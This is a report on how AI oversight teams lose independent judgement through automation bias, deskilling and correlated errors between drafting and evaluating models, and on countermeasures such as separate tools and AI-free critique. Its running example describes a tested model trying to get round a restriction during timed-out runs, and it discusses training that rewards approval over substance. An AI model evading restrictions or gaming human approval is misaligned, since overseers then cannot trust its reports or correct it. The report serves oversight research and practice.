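# Keeping human judgement independent in AI oversight teams: separate tools, rotation and AI-free review

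## How oversight teams lose independent judgement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. An oversight team is the group in an organisation that evaluates an AI system and can delay, change or stop its use. Its value depends on epistemic independence, which is a reviewer's ability to reach and defend a judgement that does not come from the AI under review or from the AI that helped write the case for it.

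Reviewers find it harder to keep their judgement independent now that they use AI themselves to draft, analyse and check. A team can have a named person at every step of a review and still reach a conclusion that no person reached independently. Organisations can adopt rules to prevent this, but there is no standard set. The rules come from aviation, medicine, auditing, peer review and human factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

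### A safety report and its reviewers

Suppose a team at an AI developer has to write a report arguing that a new model is safe to deploy. The team has run the new model through several thousand test tasks and uses one of the company's existing AI models to summarise the transcripts, write the analysis script and turn the results into text. The existing model is a drafting aid, meaning an AI tool that helps produce the work under review. The script counts every run that timed out as a pass, but in some of those runs the new model spent its time trying to get round a restriction, so the pass rate in the report is too high.

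The team next uses the same AI model as an evaluation aid (an AI tool for finding faults in work or scoring it) and asks it to look for weaknesses in the report. The model returns eleven comments, mostly on wording, and none on the timed-out runs. A reviewer reads the report alongside these comments, agrees with them and passes the report on, and a manager reads the summary and signs off.

Using one model for both jobs carries two risks. One is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. The other is correlated errors, which two reviewers or tools make on the same items more often than chance predicts. For example, a model that wrote the faulty rule about time-outs may well miss it on a second reading. The people could still have caught the fault, but they can miss it in two ways that work on very different timescales.

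### Immediate loss: the AI's answer shapes the reviewer's

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without checking. It causes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they adopt a wrong output. The reviewer who took the lack of comments on the time-outs as a good sign made an omission error. Anchoring is a related bias in which the first figure or verdict a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it.

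In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved results overall, but it also led experts to replace a correct estimate of their own with a wrong one, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate carried almost as much weight as the expert's first estimate.

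Researchers often express this pull as the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. A reviewer who first puts the new model's failure rate at 10%, then sees an AI estimate of 2% and settles on 6%, has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that moving halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. In the safety report the advice isn't independent, because the reviewer formed the first estimate by reading text that the same AI wrote. If a reviewer opens the AI's verdict before forming any view, there is no initial estimate, so nobody can calculate how far the AI moved them.

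In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 labelling decisions on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against labels made with its suggestions, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used labels from unaided people. Parts of a safety report rest on similar judgements, such as whether a transcript shows deception or confusion.

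The people who draft are open to the same influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social questions while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants did not notice the shift, and that explaining the bias to them before or after the task did not reduce it. Drafters who don't notice such a shift are less able to correct for it, although opinions on social questions probably change more easily than a finding about a test log.

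Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the drop does not apply directly to ordinary practice.

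### Slow loss: the skill fades or never forms

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A newcomer can lack the same ability because AI has done the work since their first day and they never learned it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first generation of operators to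 monitor automated systems was relying on skills from its years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The operators Bainbridge described had seconds or minutes to act, while a reviewer of a safety report may have days, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. But reviewers also lose knowledge they don't use. A senior team member who once read hundreds of raw transcripts might ask what happened to the runs that timed out, while an analyst who has only seen the drafting aid's summaries may not know that runs can time out.

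The remedies therefore differ. A team can prevent the immediate loss by having reviewers read the logs and write down a view before they see the AI's answer. This doesn't help reviewers who can no longer read the logs, because their independent view would be of little use. They need months of practice. Practice alone doesn't prevent the immediate loss, which also affected the very experienced radiologists. The losses can also make each other worse. Rosbach and colleagues found that professional experience was associated with less reliance on the AI, so a team that lets its skills fade should probably expect more automation bias as well.

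### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps, such as editing files or running code, with little human direction. They claim that overseeing these agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper is based on earlier studies and, in places, developers' accounts of their own work, not on an experiment.

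An AI agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and it asks for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. They start to assume that fluent text is correct, or that code works because it passes its tests. The agent also does the tasks that used to exercise their judgement, so their skills weaken and beginners may never build them. The problem is worse when the agent seldom needs correction, because overseers lose track of the situation and then have to intervene in something they no longer follow.

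Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will further weaken oversight of the next version. This is a case of reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure, here human approval, without achieving what the measure stands for, and it can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. In the safety report case, the loop would occur only if the developer used the team's approvals to train a later model.

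The paper sorts its remedies into six categories:

- Strategic friction makes overseers do some thinking before or alongside the AI, for example by recording a decision before they see its recommendation.
- Decision design saves attention for choices that need a person, by fixing what an agent may do without approval and grouping related actions into one review.
- Behavioural monitoring measures the oversight itself, for instance by checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay level, or whether people catch planted errors.
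- Trainings and exercises cover critical reading of AI output and regular work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling means breaks, shifts and rotation.
- Role design gives the job to people with the right expertise and no stake in approval, and removes output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these together, but acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a metric can lose its meaning once people work towards it. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. This reply is less convincing for a finished safety report, which does not change while people read it. But people need to find out about their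 mistakes in order to adapt, and a team that wrongly clears a model may not find out for months.

### Why the remedy has to be a rule of the organisation

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Their review predates today's language models, but a 2025 trial points the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of AI training that included critical evaluation of AI output. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group whose advice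 contained planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the group with error-free advice. The training did not remove the problem, though it may have helped somewhat, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Paying for accuracy does not reliably help either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports, and found that a performance bonus had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. These were crowdworkers with little at stake, but an organisation could easily recreate the condition with a review form that requires a written justification for every objection and none for approval.

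Changes to the process have better support, though the evidence is still thin. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. One group saw ChatGPT's recommendations with a note on its general accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. However, the ratings came from three other AI models, so the trial supports a gain in accuracy but has little bearing on independent judgement.

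The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on AI risks, finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An organisation has far more control over these than a single reviewer does. Reviewers cannot test themselves with planted errors, because they would know where the errors were, and a reviewer who sets the tools aside while colleagues use them will miss the deadline unless a rule allows the extra time. Mitchell and colleagues add that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits keep working even when the overseer's judgement is poor at that moment. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, likewise argues that practice without AI should be "an institutional requirement, not an individual's good intention".

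| Safeguard | What the rule requires | Loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | The team evaluates work with a different AI tool from the one that drafted it. | Immediate |
| Pre-commitment | Reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. | Immediate |
| AI-off critique | A reviewer examines a particular piece of work without AI and records the findings before seeing any AI review. | Immediate |
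| AI-off practice | Staff regularly work without AI to keep a skill, whatever the piece of work. | Slow |
| Rotation | People change tasks and tools, and move between work with AI and work without it. | Both |
| Reasoning record | The team logs who formed each judgement, when, and with what AI help. | Both, by making them visible |
| Seeded errors | The organisation plants known faults in work under review to measure whether reviewers catch them. | Both, by detecting them |

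A different evaluation aid might have caught the fault with the timed-out runs, if it did not make the same errors as the drafting aid. A reviewer checking the raw logs without AI might also have caught it, if they still knew how to recognise a timed-out run.

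## Separating the tools that draft from the tools that evaluate

A second AI tool improves a review only if it catches flaws that the first one leaves. A different model that also treats time-outs as passes would approve the faulty script in the safety report, even if it is generally a good reviewer. The team therefore needs to know how often the evaluation tool misses the flaws that the drafting tool produces. This rate can be much higher than the evaluation tool's overall error rate. The same problem arises when a developer uses a model to write or repair the software that evaluates it.

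### How correlation weakens a second check

Let a be the probability that the drafting aid leaves a given flaw in its work, and b the probability that the evaluation aid misses that flaw. The probability that both fail is:

ab + r·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between the two tools' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the tools always fail together. The formula follows from writing each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The chance that both tools fail is then the average of the product of these two numbers, which equals the product of their averages, ab, plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)).

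Suppose a = b = 0.1 and a flaw could occur in 1,000 places. The drafting aid leaves 100 flaws, and the number that survive review depends heavily on r.

| Reviewer | Share of flaws missed overall | r | Flaws left per 1,000 places | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 10% | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| AI tool | 10% | 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| AI tool | 10% | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| Person | 40% | 0 | 40 | 4% |
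| Person | 40% | 0.1 | 55 | 5.5% |

A person who misses 40% of flaws can leave fewer in a draft than a tool that misses 10%, if the person's errors are independent of the drafting aid's. The person does better when the tool's errors correlate with the drafting aid's at r = 0.5, and the tool does better only when r is below one third. If the team uses both at r = 0.5, and the person's errors are independent of both tools', 2.2% of flaws remain.

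A correlation of just 0.1 removes the person's advantage, as the last row shows. A reviewer's errors could become correlated with the drafting aid's simply because the reviewer read its summary first.

A team can estimate r for its own tools by preparing, say, 200 tasks in which a known kind of flaw might occur. For each task, it would record whether the drafting aid makes the mistake and whether the evaluation aid misses the mistake when someone plants it. If each tool fails on 20 tasks, independent failures would produce about two joint failures, while 11 joint failures would put r at 0.5. An estimate from so few failures is rough, and it may not hold for other kinds of flaw. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

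### Evidence that separately built systems share errors

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a system compares the outputs, for example by accepting any answer that two of three versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write code cheaply, people have started experimenting with many versions again.

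The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same input, according to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, described the individual versions as extremely reliable but found that several failed together far more often than chance would predict.

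After some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion covered only the problem they had set the programmers, but the result still shows that separate authors can share mistakes, possibly because they find the same parts of a task hard. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence for software that almost never fails. An oversight team with very accurate tools has a milder version of this problem, because it will observe too few joint failures to estimate r well.

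Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 13% and 33%.

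With other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

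These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas r measures how far they fail on the same items. This agreement matters for evaluation because a model that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

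Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The term c_obs measures how much two models agree, based on the probability each gives to each possible answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean they make more similar mistakes.

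In one study, nine models marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

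In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when they compared only models from different developers. If this continues, replacing an older evaluation aid with a stronger one will lower b but may raise r. Their evidence is limited because they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, used models from early 2025 or before, and found a correlation without showing its cause.

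Adding more models and taking a vote may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An oversight team that uses several evaluation aids should therefore treat one tool's objection as a reason to investigate, even when the others disagree. This will produce more false alarms for a person to check.

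### The dispute over self-preference

Correlated errors would weaken a review even if models had no bias towards their own work (self-preference). *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them, and that models better at recognising their own work showed a stronger preference. But a strong model may prefer its own summary because it is the better one, so later researchers have tried to separate bias from quality.

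Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers of about equal quality. They collected answers to 100 tasks from 20 models and had two other models score them out of 10. They then asked each of the 20 to choose between its own answer and another model's answer with a score within a quarter of a point. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only the cases where the model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the rate at which the model consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

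Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%. Making the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method relies on the two scoring models to identify equally good answers, and their scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66).

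*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with the earlier evidence. Many studies counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. But a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and might then choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave to its own.

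Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, this control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference they had first measured. When they repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, the bias disappeared, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries less support than comparable ones from other models. A bias remained in some other cases. On a general knowledge test, the largest Qwen model voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the bias.

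This correction should give an oversight team little comfort. If an evaluation aid accepts the rule about timed-out runs, the flaw survives whether the aid favours its own code or cannot tell what a time-out means. But the remedy changes, because switching to another model of similar ability would remove the first model's preference for its own work, while the new model might be just as unable to do the task. The team would need a tool or person that can do the task, or a test with a known answer.

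Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested instead whether a model accepts a correction to its own draft. Four mid-range models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A checking program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The model that wrote the draft then decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family decided in a new one.

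Across 85 drafts, the original models rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers say they could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. The result does not show that a model can review its own draft, because the researchers supplied the correction and the model did not have to find the flaw. The fresh reviewers were also different models in new conversations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of starting a new session.

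Together, the 2026 studies support a weaker claim than the 2024 one. Some models favour their own work on some tasks, and others do the opposite. A team cannot assume a bias in either direction, so it should test its tool on the work it reviews.

### What happens in real peer review

The laboratory studies mostly used short answers and let the model decide alone. In peer review, people use AI to help write both papers and reviews. ICML, a large machine learning conference, has begun to match reviewers with authors by the AI use they declare. This matching would matter if AI-assisted reviewers favoured AI-assisted papers.

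*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICML and two similar conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. It used word frequencies to estimate which texts contained a substantial amount of AI writing. At first, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. At ICLR, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

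When the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards all weak papers, by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and weak papers were more often AI-assisted. One regression still showed about half a point of extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality, but comparisons between reviews of the same paper did not confirm it.

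The leniency is a more serious concern for an oversight team than the possible favouritism, because AI-assisted reviews were most generous to weak work, and a safety report with a wrong pass rate is weak work. When the researchers had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. People who reviewed with AI help told strong papers from weak ones better than GPT-4o did, but less well than people whose reviews showed little sign of AI.

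### The effect on the person who drafts

Using a different tool for evaluation does not remove the drafting tool's influence on the writer. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue for one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later attitude survey. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social questions.

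An analyst might accept a suggested sentence saying that the new model "respected its restrictions throughout testing", build the next paragraph on it and come to believe it. If a separate evaluation tool then flags the timed-out runs, the analyst may dismiss the warning because it conflicts with the report. The risk is probably greatest when the analyst is interpreting results, such as judging whether failures look accidental, because an interpretation is harder to check than a number in a log.

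Pre-commitment can help at this stage too, if the analyst writes down the main findings from the logs, and what would count against deployment, before opening the drafting aid. The team should also give the review to someone else, because a person who has spent two weeks writing with a drafting aid is a poor independent reviewer, even if they review without AI.

### Grades of separation

Teams can separate drafting from evaluation to different degrees. The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest.

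| Separation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New session of the same model | The drafting conversation, with its instructions and earlier reasoning | The model's own gaps in knowledge and any preference for its own output |
| Different model from the same developer | Errors specific to one model | Errors from shared training data and methods, and possible favour towards related models |
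| Model from a different developer | Some of the errors that come from a shared company or architecture | Errors that capable models have in common |
| Different person | The drafter's attachment to the text, and any change of view that came from writing with AI | The influence of any AI output that the new person reads |
| No AI during the review | The influence of an AI's verdict on the reviewer | Ordinary human error, lost skill, and the framing of a report that AI helped to write |

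Starting a new session takes little effort and is worthwhile, because the evaluation aid no longer works from the reasoning that produced the draft, but it should not count as an independent review. Using a different developer's model is better, though Kim and colleagues measured a small effect of company, which suggests that switching developers removes only part of the overlap. Switching can also be impractical when the logs are confidential and the other developer's model runs on outside servers.

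The order is not strict. A second person who starts from the evaluation aid's eleven comments may be less independent than a model from another developer that works from the raw logs. The material each reviewer receives matters as much as who or what does the review. A new evaluation aid that receives only the finished report cannot detect that some passes were time-outs, because the report no longer contains that information. The team should give every reviewer the original transcripts, the script and the test criteria.

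Teams can also combine the grades of separation and save the ones that take the most work for the claims that matter most. A new session may be enough to check wording and formatting. The pass rate and the conclusion about restrictions should go to a person who did not help draft the report and examines the evidence without AI.

### Separating the critique from the verdict

An independent reviewer can still be wrong. In ordinary peer review, the person who writes the criticism usually also recommends acceptance or rejection, so a poorly supported objection can carry as much weight as a well-supported one. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who writes a critique should not decide alone what recommendation follows from it. Nobody can verify some judgements, such as how significant a finding is, when the decision is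 due, and they argue that better training or more reviewers cannot change this.

Under one proposal, a second person checks any judgement that could change the outcome before it reaches the final decision. This person asks whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the reviewer understood the work, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision, but does not repeat the whole review.

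A reviewer of the safety report might write that the script counts timed-out runs as passes. A second person would check the logs to confirm this, make sure the reviewer has read the script correctly and work out how far the pass rate falls without those runs. Someone who wrote neither the report nor the critique would then decide whether the model can go ahead. Approvals need the same check, because a reviewer who writes "no concerns" has also made a judgement that affects deployment, and a mistaken approval may do more harm than a mistaken objection.

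Wang and colleagues describe a version with two tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what it left out. In the other, people write critiques, and an AI gives each one the score that fits it best and checks its support. The tracks don't share work in progress, and a chair makes the final decision.

They tried this on a single paper, with four human supervisors, one chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors said that checking the AI's critique was easier than writing an ordinary review, while the chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder. A pilot this small can show that people can follow the procedure, but not that it improves decisions. The ease is also a reason for caution, because a supervisor who reads only the AI's critique can easily make an omission error, and just two of the four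 chose to consult the original paper. An oversight team that copies the design should require supervisors to examine the evidence first.

The chair who makes the final recommendation on a paper may also use AI. Sharma and colleagues found that when a chair's recommendation on an ICLR paper showed signs of AI writing, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher than for papers with similar review scores whose recommendations showed no such signs. This doesn't prove that AI made the chairs more generous, since chairs who use AI may differ in other ways. The chairs were probably not just copying an AI's decision, because when GPT-4o was given the reviews for 230 papers, it accepted only 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%.

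Splitting the roles is risky in a company that wants to release a model, because a manager could use the second check to play down an inconvenient objection. Wang and colleagues would let people challenge and reverse judgements, but would record any correction to a judgement that had shaped a decision. An oversight team could go further by holding deployment until the second check is complete and requiring a written reason from anyone who overrules a serious objection.

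## Running a critique without AI

In the safety report, the pass rate and the conclusion that the new model respected its restrictions most need a critique without AI. There is no standard procedure for this. The procedure below combines pre-commitment, which researchers have tested, with practical rules that are mostly untested. Whether a review without AI finds more faults than a review with AI is a separate question.

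### What the reviewer receives

A coordinator who did not help write the report gives the reviewer the report, the raw transcripts, the run logs, the analysis script and the test criteria. The coordinator holds back the AI-written summaries of the transcripts, the evaluation aid's eleven comments and any colleague's opinion.

Nobody can read several thousand transcripts closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Reading a random sample is more realistic. If a share p of the runs timed out, a random sample of n runs contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% of runs timed out, 60 transcripts give a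 95% chance. With 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and the reviewer would need about 300 transcripts to reach 95%. The reviewer would find rare cases sooner by sorting the log by run length or exit status.

The folder should also show which log entries each number in the report comes from. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

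### What the reviewer writes

The reviewer fills in five items before seeing any AI review.

| Item | What a reviewer of the safety report might write |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The new model passed 96% of its tests and did not try to get round its restrictions. |
| Strongest objection | The script counts timed-out runs as passes. Three of the 60 sampled runs timed out, and in one of them the model was trying to get round a restriction. |
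| Missing evidence | How many runs timed out in the full set, and what the model was doing in them. |
| Provisional verdict | Do not deploy until the team has recounted the passes. |
| Confidence | 95% that the true pass rate is lower than reported, and 60% that the difference is large enough to matter. |

Restating the main claim shows whether the reviewer has understood it. The line for missing evidence matters because people are less willing to admit ignorance once an AI has offered an answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 16 percentage points less often when they had access to AI advice. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the effect.

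A reviewer who writes down only the findings can still defer to the AI on the decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate. The reviewer of the safety report could likewise record the time-outs correctly and then accept an AI's conclusion that they don't affect deployment.

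When the five items are complete, the reviewer sends them to the coordinator, who stores a dated copy that the reviewer cannot edit. The team can then refer to this judgement in its reasoning record.

### Which tools stay on

The term "without AI" needs a definition because ordinary office software now includes many AI features. A workable test is whether a tool only carries out the reviewer's instructions or also suggests what to notice, think or write.

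| Tool | During the critique | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, filters, spreadsheets | On | The reviewer decides what to look for. |
| Spelling checker | On | It corrects words and leaves the argument alone. |
| Grammar tool that rewrites sentences, autocomplete | Off | It can change how strong a claim sounds, or supply the claim. |
| Web search | On, without AI-written answers | The reviewer may need a definition or a software manual. |
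| AI search that ranks transcripts by relevance | Off | The ranking decides which evidence the reviewer sees. |
| AI coding assistant | Off | It may repeat the drafting aid's mistake about time-outs. |
| Machine translation, dictation | On if needed, with a note | Without it, some reviewers could not do the work. |

The rule on autocomplete has some support from the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased suggestions shifted writers' attitudes. The other rules are matters of judgement, and researchers have set them differently. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) let doctors use Google and the medical database PubMed during the "unaided" stage. An oversight team should probably be stricter about Google, since it may now put an AI-written answer above its search results.

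### Opening the AI review

Once the critique is locked, the evaluation aid reviews the same evidence in a new session, without access to the critique. Everett and colleagues had one group of clinicians paste their own answers into a customised version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the clinician's answers. A reviewer who shares the critique first may therefore get agreement that looks like confirmation.

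The reviewer then answers every AI comment in a line or two, citing a log entry or a line of the script. Suppose the AI review attributes the time-outs to a server fault. This is plausible, but the reviewer should check the server log before withdrawing the objection. If the fault explains most of the time-outs but not the run in which the model was working around a restriction, the reviewer narrows the objection instead of withdrawing it. The reviewer keeps the original entry on file and records in the revised one what changed, which evidence prompted the change and whether the AI pointed to that evidence.

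Rejecting a comment should take as much effort as accepting one. The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed the risk of making it harder to object, but a form that asks for reasons only when the reviewer changes the verdict could encourage stubbornness instead.

### Why the judgement comes first

An AI's output can change where a person looks as well as what they conclude. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the finding. They also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for shorter periods. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that the evaluation aid found nothing wrong with the time-outs may never open those transcripts. A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's output has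 already searched the transcripts and has a view to compare with the AI's.

Much of the interest in this idea comes from two experiments that did not use a real AI and were done before language models were common in professional work.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think instead of relying on a shortcut. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, participants either decided first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

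| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a pause. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system less also tended to do better when it was wrong, so complaints from reviewers are not enough reason to drop the procedure.

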